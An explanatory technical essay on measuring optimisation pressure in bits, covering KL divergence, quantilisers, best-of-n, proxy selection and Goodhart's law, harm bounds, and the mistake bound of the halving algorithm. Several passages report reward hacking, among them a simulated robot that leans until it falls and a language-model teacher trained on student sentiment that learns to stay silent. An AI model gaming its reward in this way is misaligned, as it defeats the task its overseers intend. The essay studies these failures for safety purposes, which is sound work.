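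Because of this averaging, a limit on KL divergence restricts rare successes much less than a limit on halvings does. The entropy h(s) is at most 1, so the bound implies

s ≤ (KL + 1) / b(t).

Nine bits of KL divergence may thus allow a success probability of up to 10% for a target that requires 100 bits, whereas nine halvings would allow only 2^-91.

How bits are defined also matters for averages. The table compares four optimisers that all average 15 points and therefore get 5.15 bits on Hubinger's measure. The quantiliser breaks ties in a fixed order. The third column gives the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the optimiser raises any policy's probability.

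| What the optimiser does | KL divergence, bits | Largest increase, bits | Lowest score | Chance of 18 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes ten switches, leaves ten to chance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.5% |
| Perfect board half the time, otherwise random | 9.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Quantiliser | 5.15 | 5.15 | 14 | 0.7% |
| Sets each switch correctly with probability 0.75 | 3.77 | 11.7 | 0 | 9.1% |

The quantiliser has the smallest increase for any single policy and by far the best guarantee. But it has the lowest chance of reaching 18, because nearly all its choices score 14, 15 or 16. If it shared the places at the threshold equally among all settings that score 14, its KL divergence would fall to 4.54 bits. The optimiser in the last row has the lowest KL divergence possible for an average of 15, but it can still produce a board with every switch wrong.

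The differences are just as large at a fixed KL divergence, which limits the average but does not determine it. The optimiser that tosses a coin uses 9 bits and averages 15. Setting each switch correctly with a probability of about 0.873 also uses 9 bits, but averages 17.45. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), a paper on selection by imperfect scores, makes the general point that rules with equal KL divergence can have different gains.

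### A ceiling on the average gain

The optimiser in the last row of the table is an exponential tilt. A tilt multiplies each policy's probability by e^(ηU(a)), where η is positive, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each extra point of performance multiplies a policy's relative likelihood by the same factor. On the board this factor is 3, because each switch is three times as likely to be right as wrong.

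*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that for bounded performance the tilt is the unique best choice for anyone who wants to maximise average performance minus KL/η, with KL in nats. Let Z be the average of e^(ηU) under p. For every optimiser,

average U − KL/η = (1/η) ln Z − (1/η) × (KL divergence from the optimiser to the tilt).

The last KL divergence cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is at most (1/η) ln Z. Only the tilt attains this value, so no other optimiser with the same KL divergence can have a higher average.

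The identity also yields a general ceiling when performance has light tails, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Measure U from its average under p, so that the optimiser's average is its gain over chance. The precise condition, which mathematicians call sub-Gaussian, is that ln Z ≤ η²σ²/2 for every η. For a normal distribution σ is the standard deviation. Substituting the condition into the identity gives

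gain ≤ KL/η + ησ²/2.

This holds for every positive η, so one can pick the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is η = √(2·KL)/σ, and the result is

gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the ceiling without assuming that performance is bounded. In earlier experiments with language models, reward grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Mroueh attributes this limit to the tails of the reward under the original model, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. He also shows that if performance has light tails under the optimised distribution, a second ceiling applies, with the roles of the two distributions swapped, and average performance cannot exceed the lower of the two.

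On the board, σ² is 5. The tilt with an average of 15 has a KL divergence of 3.77 bits, or 2.62 nats, so its gain can be at most √(2 × 5 × 2.62) = 5.11 points. Its actual gain is 5. The ceiling is less informative at higher divergences because it doesn't depend on the highest possible score, which is 20. Above 14.4 bits, it allows a gain of more than 10 points, which would put the average above 20.

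For a normal distribution, the ceiling is exact. Tilting shifts the bell curve towards higher values without changing its width, and a shift of m standard deviations has a KL divergence of m²/2 nats. A quantiliser falls somewhat short of this ceiling, as the next table shows.

| Bits | Cut-off for the best 2^-k | Average of the best 2^-k | Highest average for this KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
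| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| 20 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 5.27 |

All the values are in standard deviations above the mean. *Common Selection Scenarios*, a guide to such calculations, warns that the cut-off is only a lower bound on the average, because it is the value of the worst candidate selected. For example, the one-in-a-million cut-off is 4.76, while the people above it average 4.96.

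Average performance grows slowly with the number of bits. Going from ten bits to twenty makes the set of policies a thousand times smaller, but raises its average performance by less than half.

### Bounded and heavy-tailed performance

The gain in average performance from another bit depends on how rare the exceptional policies are and how much better they are than the rest. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best 2^-k of policies average 1 − 2^-k/2, so each bit halves the distance to a perfect score. If scores follow an exponential distribution, each bit raises the average by the same amount, 0.693 times the mean score of all policies.

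In a heavy-tailed distribution, each additional bit can raise average performance by more than the previous one. For example, if the probability that a policy scores above x is 1/x² for x of at least 1, the mean score is 2. The best 2^-k of policies score above 2^(k/2), and their average is twice that cut-off. Each bit therefore multiplies the average by about 1.41.

| Halvings | Even spread from 0 to 1 | Normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Heavy-tailed, mean 2 |
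|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 2.25 | 4.47 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 3.37 | 7.93 | 64 |
| 20 | 0.9999995 | 4.96 | 14.9 | 2,048 |

The square-root ceiling does not apply to the last two columns. For tails like those of the exponential distribution, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence, making the ceiling √(2σ²·KL) + c·KL, where c depends on the tail. He suggests that a reference model with heavier tails could therefore raise the limit on improvement. He also notes that a bounded reward would automatically have light tails, but most reward models have no built-in upper limit.

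For the heavy-tailed distribution, a limit on KL divergence puts no ceiling on average performance. Consider an optimiser that draws from p 99.9% of the time and from the best 2^-100 of policies the rest of the time. Its KL divergence is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 bits, because the divergence of a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of its components' divergences. The best 2^-100 of policies average about 2.25 × 10^15, so this optimiser averages more than two trillion. An optimiser that draws from further into the tail, but less often, can have an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence at the same time.

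A limit on halvings does not have this loophole. If an optimiser makes no policy more than 2^k times as likely as p does, and no policy has negative performance, its average performance is at most 2^k times the average under p. (Applied to harm instead of performance, the same inequality is the quantiliser bound that MIRI described.) So for heavy-tailed performance, a limit of 0.1 halvings is very different from a limit of 0.1 bits of KL divergence. An optimiser limited to 0.1 halvings can raise the average of any non-negative score by no more than about 7%.

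### Best-of-n

The simplest practical optimiser draws n policies from p and keeps the one that scores highest. This method is called best-of-n. Developers use it with language models by generating n answers and choosing the one with the highest reward.

Assume for now that no two policies have the same score, and that each has a negligible probability. Give every policy a percentile u between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a random draw scores no higher. The best of n draws is at or below percentile u only if all n draws are, which has probability u^n. Compared with p, best-of-n therefore makes a policy at percentile u more or less likely by a factor of

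n·u^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same formula. To get the KL divergence, one averages the logarithm of this factor over the policies that best-of-n chooses. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For large n, the KL divergence of the best of n draws is one nat, or 1.44 bits, below ln n. For the best of 1,024 draws it is 8.56 bits, compared with ten bits for the quantiliser that keeps the best 1/1,024.

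The formula does not contain the scores, because best-of-n uses only their order. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* describes best-of-n as an exponential tilt of the log percentile rather than the raw score.

Hubinger described a quantiliser as basically equivalent to drawing 1/q actions and picking the best. The two are close, but the quantiliser has the higher average score. The factor n·u^(n−1) is never larger than n, so best-of-n makes no policy more than n times as likely. Among all optimisers within this limit, the quantiliser with q = 1/n has the highest average, whatever the distribution of scores.

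On average, about twice as many policies rank above best-of-n's choice as above the quantiliser's. The quantiliser's choice is equally likely to fall anywhere in the best 1/n of policies, so on average 1/(2n) of all policies rank above it. If best-of-n's n draws from p are followed by one more, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The extra draw therefore beats the chosen policy with probability 1/(n + 1), which is the average share of policies that rank above the choice. With n = 10, the shares are 5% for the quantiliser and 9.1% for best-of-n. The ratio is 2n/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as n grows.

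Best-of-n also doesn't guarantee a policy from the best 1/n. The chance that all n draws miss that group is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n, whereas a quantiliser always picks from it.

For a normal distribution, the best of several random draws averages slightly less than a quantiliser with the same number of bits. The best of 32 draws averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.25 for the 5-bit quantiliser. The averages are 3.25 and 3.37 for 1,024 draws and 10 bits, and 4.87 and 4.96 for about a million draws and 20 bits. On the board, the best of 1,024 random settings averages 16.94 points, compared with 17.23 for the quantiliser, and scores below 17 more than a quarter of the time.

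The quantiliser does better than best-of-n at an equal number of halvings, but worse at equal KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues studied a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one reaches a fixed reward. Its final answer has the same distribution as a quantiliser's. They show that if a share q of answers reaches the threshold, the KL divergence is ln(1/q) nats, and the procedure beats a random answer with probability 1 − q/2. The best of 32 draws has a KL divergence of 3.60 bits, and on average 3.0% of answers rank above it. A quantiliser with the same KL divergence chooses at random from the best 8.2% of answers, and on average 4.1% of answers rank above its choice.

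### When the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which papers had for years treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is in general only an upper bound. In their simple example, a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and one is better than the other. With enough draws, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer. This amounts to ruling out half of the possibilities, so the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

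The derivation above assumes that no single policy has a noticeable share of the probability, and it breaks down when one does. Once further draws mostly repeat earlier answers, they no longer change the distribution. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For the best of 32 draws from a million equally likely answers, the error is at most 0.002 nats. But when n times the probability of the best answer is large, the error has no upper limit. With L equally likely answers, the true KL divergence levels off when n is around L.

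This proof covers a finite number of answers with distinct rewards. Mroueh extended it to infinite spaces and to rewards that several answers share. His argument first calculates the KL divergence for draws from an exponential distribution, where the formula is exact. Converting these draws into rewards, and the rewards into answers, cannot increase the KL divergence, so the formula remains an upper bound. It is exact if the reward identifies each answer uniquely and takes a continuous range of values.

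The board has only 21 possible scores, so ties are common even though no single setting is likely. If best-of-n chooses at random among tied settings, the best of 1,024 draws has a KL divergence of 8.28 bits instead of the 8.56 bits the formula gives.

An upper bound is enough to show that an optimiser has not moved far from p. However, papers that used the formula overstated the KL divergence best-of-n needed to reach a given performance, which made the method look slightly worse than it is. More recent work takes the correction into account. For example, *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), a paper on generating molecules with desired properties, cites the formula as an upper bound on the KL divergence.

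Beirami and colleagues propose another estimate for cases where the formula is too loose. It also uses ε, the probability that the reference model assigned to the chosen answer. The estimate stays close to the formula when nε is small and approaches ln(1/ε) when nε is large. They conjecture that on average it is never below the true value. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but they have not proved it.

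Best-of-n achieves close to the highest average reward possible for a given KL divergence, but n has to be a whole number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that picks the number of draws at random. Adjusting the average number of draws continuously gives any KL divergence between those of neighbouring values of n. By the paper's calculations, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is almost as low as that of the exponential tilt with the same average reward. The tilt is hard to compute directly for a language model, whereas Best-of-Poisson only requires generating answers and comparing their rewards.

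## What the guarantee becomes when the optimiser selects on a proxy

An optimiser can rarely select directly on the performance people care about, so it usually ranks policies by a proxy. A proxy is a score that stands in for performance, such as an exam mark or the rating a trained model gives to an answer. Halving the policies by proxy still counts towards k, because k depends only on how much of the reference distribution survives, but it may bring the survivors no closer to the target set.

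Suppose someone sets the twenty switches from a wiring diagram that shows four of them in the wrong position. The proxy is the number of switches that match the diagram. Discarding every setting with fewer than 18 matches takes 12.28 halvings and leaves 211 settings, as before. Their true scores now range from 14 to 18 and average 14.86, and only six of them reach 18. The optimiser has guaranteed 14 points, which 4.12 halvings would have guaranteed if it had selected on the true score. If it continues to 20 halvings, the only setting left is the one in the diagram, which scores 16.

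The diagram overstates a score by at most four points, so a guaranteed proxy score of at least 18 still guarantees a true score of at least 14. If a proxy can overstate performance by any amount, selecting on it guarantees nothing about true performance, which can then be described only in terms of averages and probabilities.

### Normal errors

Let X be the error, so that a policy's proxy score is U + X. Suppose that under p, performance and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score then has variance 2 and standard deviation about 1.41. Since U and X have the same distribution, on average half of a high proxy score comes from performance and half from error.

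A quantiliser that makes ten halvings on the proxy reaches an average proxy score 3.37 of the proxy's standard deviations above the mean, which equals 4.77 standard deviations of true performance. Half of that is performance, so true performance averages 2.39 standard deviations above its mean. Ten halvings on true performance would give an average of 3.37, and reaching 2.39 would take only about 5.5 halvings, so selecting on the noisy proxy loses about 4.5 of the ten bits.

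Measured by KL divergence, exactly half the bits are wasted when performance and error have equal variance. An exponential tilt on the proxy then shifts both upwards by the same amount and uses the same number of bits on each, but only the shift in performance is useful. More generally, the useful share of the bits is the square of the correlation between proxy and performance, so if the error has three times the variance of performance, only a quarter of the bits are useful.

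Selecting on a proxy weakens the guarantee more than it lowers the average. Ten halvings on performance itself guarantee a policy at least 3.10 standard deviations above the mean. With ten halvings on the proxy, the chance of reaching that level is about one in six, and no minimum is guaranteed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy always helps, though less than selecting on performance itself would. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with other error distributions the benefit can disappear entirely.

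In their theorem the optimiser keeps every policy whose proxy score is at least w, and w then grows without limit. In terms of bits, k goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that performance and error are independent and that performance has a finite mean. The error has to be *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does. (In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the two errors is nearly always responsible for it.) Finally, the tail of performance has to be sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error: for some power m > 1,

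w^m · P(U > w) / P(X > w) → 0.

Under these assumptions,

average of U given U + X ≥ w → average of U under p.

The proxy score of the survivors rises without limit, while their true performance returns to what it would have been with no selection.

The proof works by comparing the ways a policy could reach a very high threshold. Extremely high performance is much rarer than an extremely large error. Fairly high performance combined with a fairly large error is also less likely than one enormous error, because the error has a heavy tail. Very poor performance would need an even larger error to make up for it. That leaves policies with ordinary performance and an enormous error. Selection barely favours the better ones among these, because the tail of the error is so flat that an error of w − 1 is hardly more common than an error of w.

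The table shows the size of the effect when performance is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. In the last column, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x ≥ 1.

| Halvings | Average performance, direct selection | Proxy with normal error | Proxy with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 2.39 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 4.96 | 3.51 | 0.002 |

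With the heavy-tailed error, performance peaks at about 0.85 after a little more than two halvings. Further halvings lower performance, even though the average proxy score keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors. If the error X is independent of performance, performance has no upper limit, and P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) goes to zero as x grows, as it does for a normal distribution, then average performance grows without limit as the optimiser makes more halvings. An exponential error lies between the two cases. If its mean is 1 and performance is standard normal, average performance levels off at 1. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier write-up of the results, concludes that one shouldn't optimise too hard for a measurement with heavy-tailed error but can go "full speed ahead" if the error is light-tailed.

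"Catastrophic" here means a return to average performance, though the word may suggest something worse. The write-up draws an analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a second task loses its ability at the first but does not become much worse than random at it. Others had already formalised how pursuing one goal can damage another. The write-up's new point was that selection can be useless even when the error is unrelated to performance.

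The same thing can happen under a limit on KL divergence, which does not bound the average of a heavy-tailed score. If performance has light tails, a very small divergence can hardly change its average, however high the proxy score. This version does not assume independence, but it shows only that such optimisers exist. Kwa and colleagues note that other optimisers also score highly, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on this version, adds that the result implies nothing about performance if performance is also heavy-tailed.

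Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score text as human raters might, to see whether real proxies have such errors. Rewards for text from a chat model looked roughly normal, but the distribution of rewards for random strings was ambiguous in one model. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (19.3 bits) from the chat model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

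Light tails are reassuring only if the error is independent of performance, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't. In one of their examples, performance is standard normal, and the error is zero except for policies whose performance lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of performance. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre policies, since only they can have a large error. The paper gives the limit of average performance as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre policies. With either limit, performance eventually stops improving. If only policies with performance between −2 and −1 had any error, the limit would be −1, which is worse than no selection.

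### A limit on harm

One guarantee survives any error in the proxy. Let c(a) be the cost of policy a, where no cost is negative, and let π(a) be the probability that the optimiser chooses a. If the optimiser makes no policy more than 2^k times as likely as p does, then π(a) ≤ 2^k p(a). Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all policies gives

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ 2^k Σ p(a) c(a).

Under Taylor's bound for quantilisers, k bits of selection can raise the expected cost by a factor of at most 2^k. In MIRI's examples, drawing from the best 10% of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of drawing from the reference distribution, and drawing from the best 1% has at most a hundred times. The bound holds for every cost function, including ones nobody has thought of.

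No weaker restriction gives the same protection. If an optimiser made some policy more than 2^k times as likely, the bound would fail when that policy was the only harmful one. A limit on KL divergence isn't enough, because an optimiser could still make a few harmful policies far more than 2^k times as likely, as long as it rarely chose them.

The bound does not guarantee good performance. If each wrong switch on the board carries a penalty of one point, a random setting has an average penalty of ten. After ten halvings, the bound is 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 points, but the penalty on a board with twenty switches can't exceed 20. The optimiser that fixes ten switches in the wrong position therefore satisfies the bound.

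To turn the bound into a statement about performance, one has to assume something about the proxy. Carey writes performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, so the proxy never understates performance, and that under p the proxy overstates it by ℓ on average. The overstatement is then a cost, and

average performance ≥ average proxy score − 2^k ℓ.

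If the proxy can also understate performance, by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further (2^k − 1)c. With ten halvings and c = 1, that is 1,023 points. The loss is this large because hidden merits may offset hidden faults under p, and selection can remove the merits while multiplying the faults. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, Carey shows that only imitation (drawing from p with no selection) keeps any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, not from a quantiliser in between.

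Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and under a standard learning algorithm it leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the full optimisers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation of human players only on the hopping task, when selecting the best 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where theory offered a guarantee. The experiments were small, with five runs each, and the quantilisers only approximated the distribution that the theory assumes, so the results are weak evidence either way.

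### When the limit is too loose

Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under p. After ten halvings, the bound allows a chance of about one in a thousand, and after twenty it allows certainty. The formula is the same one that limited the chance of success, 2^(k − b), but b is now the number of bits the catastrophe requires. If good performance requires more bits than the catastrophe, no choice of k makes good performance likely while the bound still rules out the catastrophe.

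It is also difficult to show that a catastrophe is rare enough. If n draws from p produce none, one can say with 95% confidence that its probability under p is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk after ten halvings is below 1% therefore takes about 300,000 draws without a catastrophe, and showing this for twenty halvings takes more than 300 million.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound further, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an optimiser sets twenty switches one at a time, a limit of one halving per switch still lets it make one particular board 2^20 times as likely as chance would. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole sequence of decisions, as it does when a policy is a complete rule for all situations.

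The other difficulty MIRI mentions arises when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The expected cost under p is then already high, and p is acceptable only because its expected benefit is equally high. A bound on cost alone allows the optimiser to multiply that cost without keeping the benefit.

A common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that building an unrestricted maximiser can be a good-enough plan. For a quantiliser, the risk of choosing such a plan depends on the base distribution p. If p gives the plan a probability of one in a billion, ten halvings raise it to at most about one in a million.

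### Choosing the number of bits

The bound suggests using more halvings when there is evidence that the proxy is more accurate. Suppose the proxy differs from true performance by ε points on average under p. After k halvings, the average difference is at most 2^k ε, so average performance is at least the average proxy score minus 2^k ε. The best k maximises this lower limit.

Suppose the proxy scores on the board have the same distribution as the true scores but are wrong by 0.01 points on average, for instance because one setting in a hundred is off by one point. The best whole number of halvings is then six, at which the quantiliser averages 15.48 on the proxy and at least 14.83 in true performance. Ten halvings would raise the proxy average to 17.23 but lower the guaranteed average to 6.99. If the average error is 0.001, the best number is nine, with a guaranteed average of 16.26. As a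 rough rule, the best number of halvings rises by one each time the average error halves.

A more general proposal replaces the single proxy with a learned probability distribution over possible performance functions. It relies on a *generalisation bound*, which limits a learner's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. Here the error is how improbable a policy's true performance is under the learned distribution, measured by a negative logarithm shifted so that it can't fall below zero, and the average is over policies drawn from p. Selection by k bits can multiply that average by at most 2^k. One then picks the way of choosing policies that has the best average performance in the worst case, across all performance functions consistent with the loosened limit. The result is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it also avoids the policies with the highest scores,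 because the estimates for them are too uncertain.

This rule calculates k instead of leaving it to taste, which may make it harder to justify a little extra optimisation whenever that looks beneficial. The temptation remains because a cautious limit can rule out most of the useful policies. The evidence is also limited by which cases people can evaluate, and it covers no situations to which p assigns zero probability.

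### When p is a learned imitation

So far p has been the distribution people trust, for example the behaviour of careful human operators. In practice developers have only a model trained to imitate p. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that keeping an optimiser close to the imitator may do little to keep it close to p.

They first point out that KL divergence, unlike a distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, and the imitator takes it once in a million times. The imitator is then an excellent approximation of them. An optimiser that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it occasionally takes an action they never take.

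The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable way the people might behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the proxy almost optimally. If describing the event, the proxy and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^-Δ of the original's weight. The data cannot reduce this share, because the two programs make the same predictions until the event. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the near-optimal policy at least 2^-Δ of its probability, and an optimiser can adopt that policy with about Δ bits of optimisation.

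Δ can be small if the event is simple to describe, and Δ does not depend on how safely the people behaved. The proof bounds the increase for every sequence of actions, so a cap on halvings fails in the same way as a cap on KL divergence. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. In Taylor's bound, the expected cost under p now includes everything the imitator cannot rule out.

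To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They capped the KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) for a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. Under the higher cap, it used many of its allowed bits early on to establish the silence, and staying silent then added almost no divergence. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons.

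A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained model had moved further from real teachers than from their imitator. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The theorem also describes an ideal that no real system matches, and it shows that a harmful policy is within the budget, but not that training will find it.

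Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. An optimiser that makes no action sequence more than 2^k times as likely as this imitator does therefore makes none more than 2^k times as likely as the trusted people do, and Taylor's bound again holds relative to them. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it may have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations.

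## How many trials it takes to make the halvings

The required bits b(t) measure how many halvings a performance level needs, but not how many trials it takes to make them. On the board of twenty switches, someone who learns only whether each setting passes needs thousands of trials on average to reach 18, while someone who sees the score after every trial can reach a perfect score in 21 trials.

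### Blind trials

Suppose a person tries random settings and stops at the first one that scores at least t. Let m be the average number of trials this takes. The first trial always happens, and with probability 1 − p(G) it fails and leaves the person back at the start. So m = 1 + (1 − p(G))·m, which gives

m = 1/p(G) = 2^b(t).

On average, it takes 1,048,576 / 211, or about 4,970, trials to get a score of 18 or better. Each further bit doubles that number, and a perfect board takes more than a million trials on average.

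The search is equally likely to stop at any of the 211 passing settings, so it wastes no halvings. However, it uses a great many trials.

The number of trials also varies widely around its average. All of n trials fail with probability (1 − p(G))^n, which is at most e^(−n·p(G)). Reducing the chance of failure to δ therefore takes about

ln(1/δ) · 2^b(t)

trials. For a score of 18, an even chance of success takes about 3,445 trials and a 99% chance about 22,900.

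Never repeating a failed setting helps very little here. It cuts the average number of trials needed to reach 18 only from 4,970 to 4,946, but it halves the average for the single perfect setting, to about 524,000.

### Feedback along the way

If the board displays its score, the person can test one switch at a time. The first trial shows the score of a starting setting. Flipping a switch raises the score by one if the switch was wrong and lowers it by one if it was right. After 19 flips, the person knows the correct positions of 19 switches and can work out the twentieth from the starting score, so the 21st trial can be the perfect setting. A perfect board requires 20 bits with or without the score display, but without it the search can take up to 1,048,576 trials, even if the person never repeats a setting.

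In the cases in between, the 20 switches form m groups of equal size, and each group has a light that comes on when all its switches are correct. A person who works through the groups in turn, trying random positions within each, needs m · 2^(20/m) trials on average.

| Groups | Switches in each | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 |
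| 20 | 1 | 40 |

One extra light cuts the number of trials by a factor of 512. The bits for each group still add up to 20, but the trials now add up too, whereas without the extra light they would multiply.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky uses the same point to answer creationists who note that atoms shaken in a box would practically never form a rabbit. He agrees, but natural selection doesn't have to produce a rabbit in one go. It keeps chance mutations that help and builds on them over billions of years.

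### The halving algorithm

In a well-known result from learning theory, the number of bits limits the number of mistakes rather than the number of trials. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considers a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each answer whether it was right. A fixed rule determines the correct answers, and the learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the rule.

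The *halving algorithm* keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the answers so far. For each new question, it gives the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give. If that answer is wrong, every hypothesis in the majority drops out, so each mistake removes at least half of the list. The true rule never drops out. The list therefore never becomes empty, and the number of mistakes is at most

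log₂(number of hypotheses at the start).

With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions an adversary asks or in what order. But the adversary controls when the mistakes happen, for instance by repeating one question a thousand times before asking a new one.

The proof also works for unequal starting probabilities p. If the learner predicts by majority vote, with each hypothesis weighted by its probability under p, every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The learner therefore makes at most −log₂ p(h) mistakes, where h is the true rule, so it makes few mistakes when p(h) is high.

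On the board, a hypothesis is a guess at the correct positions of all twenty switches, and a question asks for the position of one switch. There are 2^20 hypotheses, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. Littlestone also shows how to turn such a learner into one that proposes complete rules. After each wrong proposal, a teacher points out one case in which it fails. The learner needs at most one more proposal than the number of mistakes. On the board, where the teacher points to one wrong switch each time, that means at most 21 proposals.

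An algorithm can need far more trials than the limit on its mistakes. Suppose each question is "Is this exact setting the correct one?" The answer is no under nearly all the remaining hypotheses, so the algorithm answers no and is almost always right. Each correct "no" removes only one hypothesis. The algorithm makes at most one mistake, when the correct setting comes up, but this may take about a million questions. Littlestone uses a class of this kind to show that the maximum number of mistakes can be far below the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For other classes, the maximum equals the logarithm. For example, if the learner has to locate a threshold in a row of 2^n possible places, an adversary who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can force n mistakes.

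Halving the list is not always the best strategy either. In another of Littlestone's examples there are nine hypotheses, and on one question five predict no and four predict yes. The halving algorithm predicts no. If it is wrong, the four remaining hypotheses can cause two more mistakes, for a total of three. The five that predict no can cause only one more mistake, so a learner that predicts yes makes at most two in all. It is better to follow the group that could still cause more mistakes, even when it is the smaller group.

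The guarantee assumes one hypothesis on the list is perfect. If none is, the algorithm may discard all of them, including one that was right 99% of the time. A single false report can also remove the true rule permanently. Later methods give a hypothesis less weight after an error instead of discarding it.

The other difficulty is that making few mistakes can take an enormous amount of computation. Littlestone introduces the algorithm with the condition "if computational resources are no issue". It has to evaluate every remaining hypothesis on every question, which takes about a million calculations on the first question with 20 switches and about 10^30 with 100.

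Littlestone's main contribution, an algorithm called Winnow, avoids this problem for some simple kinds of rule. Suppose the answer is yes exactly when at least one of k relevant attributes is present, out of n attributes in total. Winnow gives every attribute a weight of 1 and predicts yes if the weights of the attributes present add up to more than n/2. After a wrong "no" it doubles the weights of the attributes present, and after a wrong "yes" it sets them to zero. It makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes.

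With three relevant attributes among a thousand, Winnow makes at most 61 mistakes. There are about 166 million ways to choose the three, so the halving algorithm would make at most 27 mistakes, but it would have to keep track of all 166 million, while Winnow keeps track of a thousand weights.

### Selection and training

In Wentworth's argument about recruitment, an employer who wants someone with k bits of skill has to test about 2^k people to find one. Training someone in several independent skills takes the sum of the times needed for each. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* concludes that the number of people to test grows exponentially with the number of skills, while training time should grow roughly linearly, provided that people know how to train the skills at all.

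Suppose an employer wants someone in the top eighth for each of several independent skills, and teaching one skill to that level takes as much effort as testing 10,000 people. Finding someone with five skills takes about 33,000 tests, while training someone in all five takes the equivalent of 50,000. For six skills, finding someone takes about 262,000 tests, and training takes the equivalent of 60,000.

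Selection is also limited to the roughly 34 bits that come from testing everyone on Earth. Eleven skills at this level take 33 bits, so about one living person has all of them. Twelve take 36 bits, so probably nobody has all twelve. Training has no such limit, because it can produce people better than anyone now alive.

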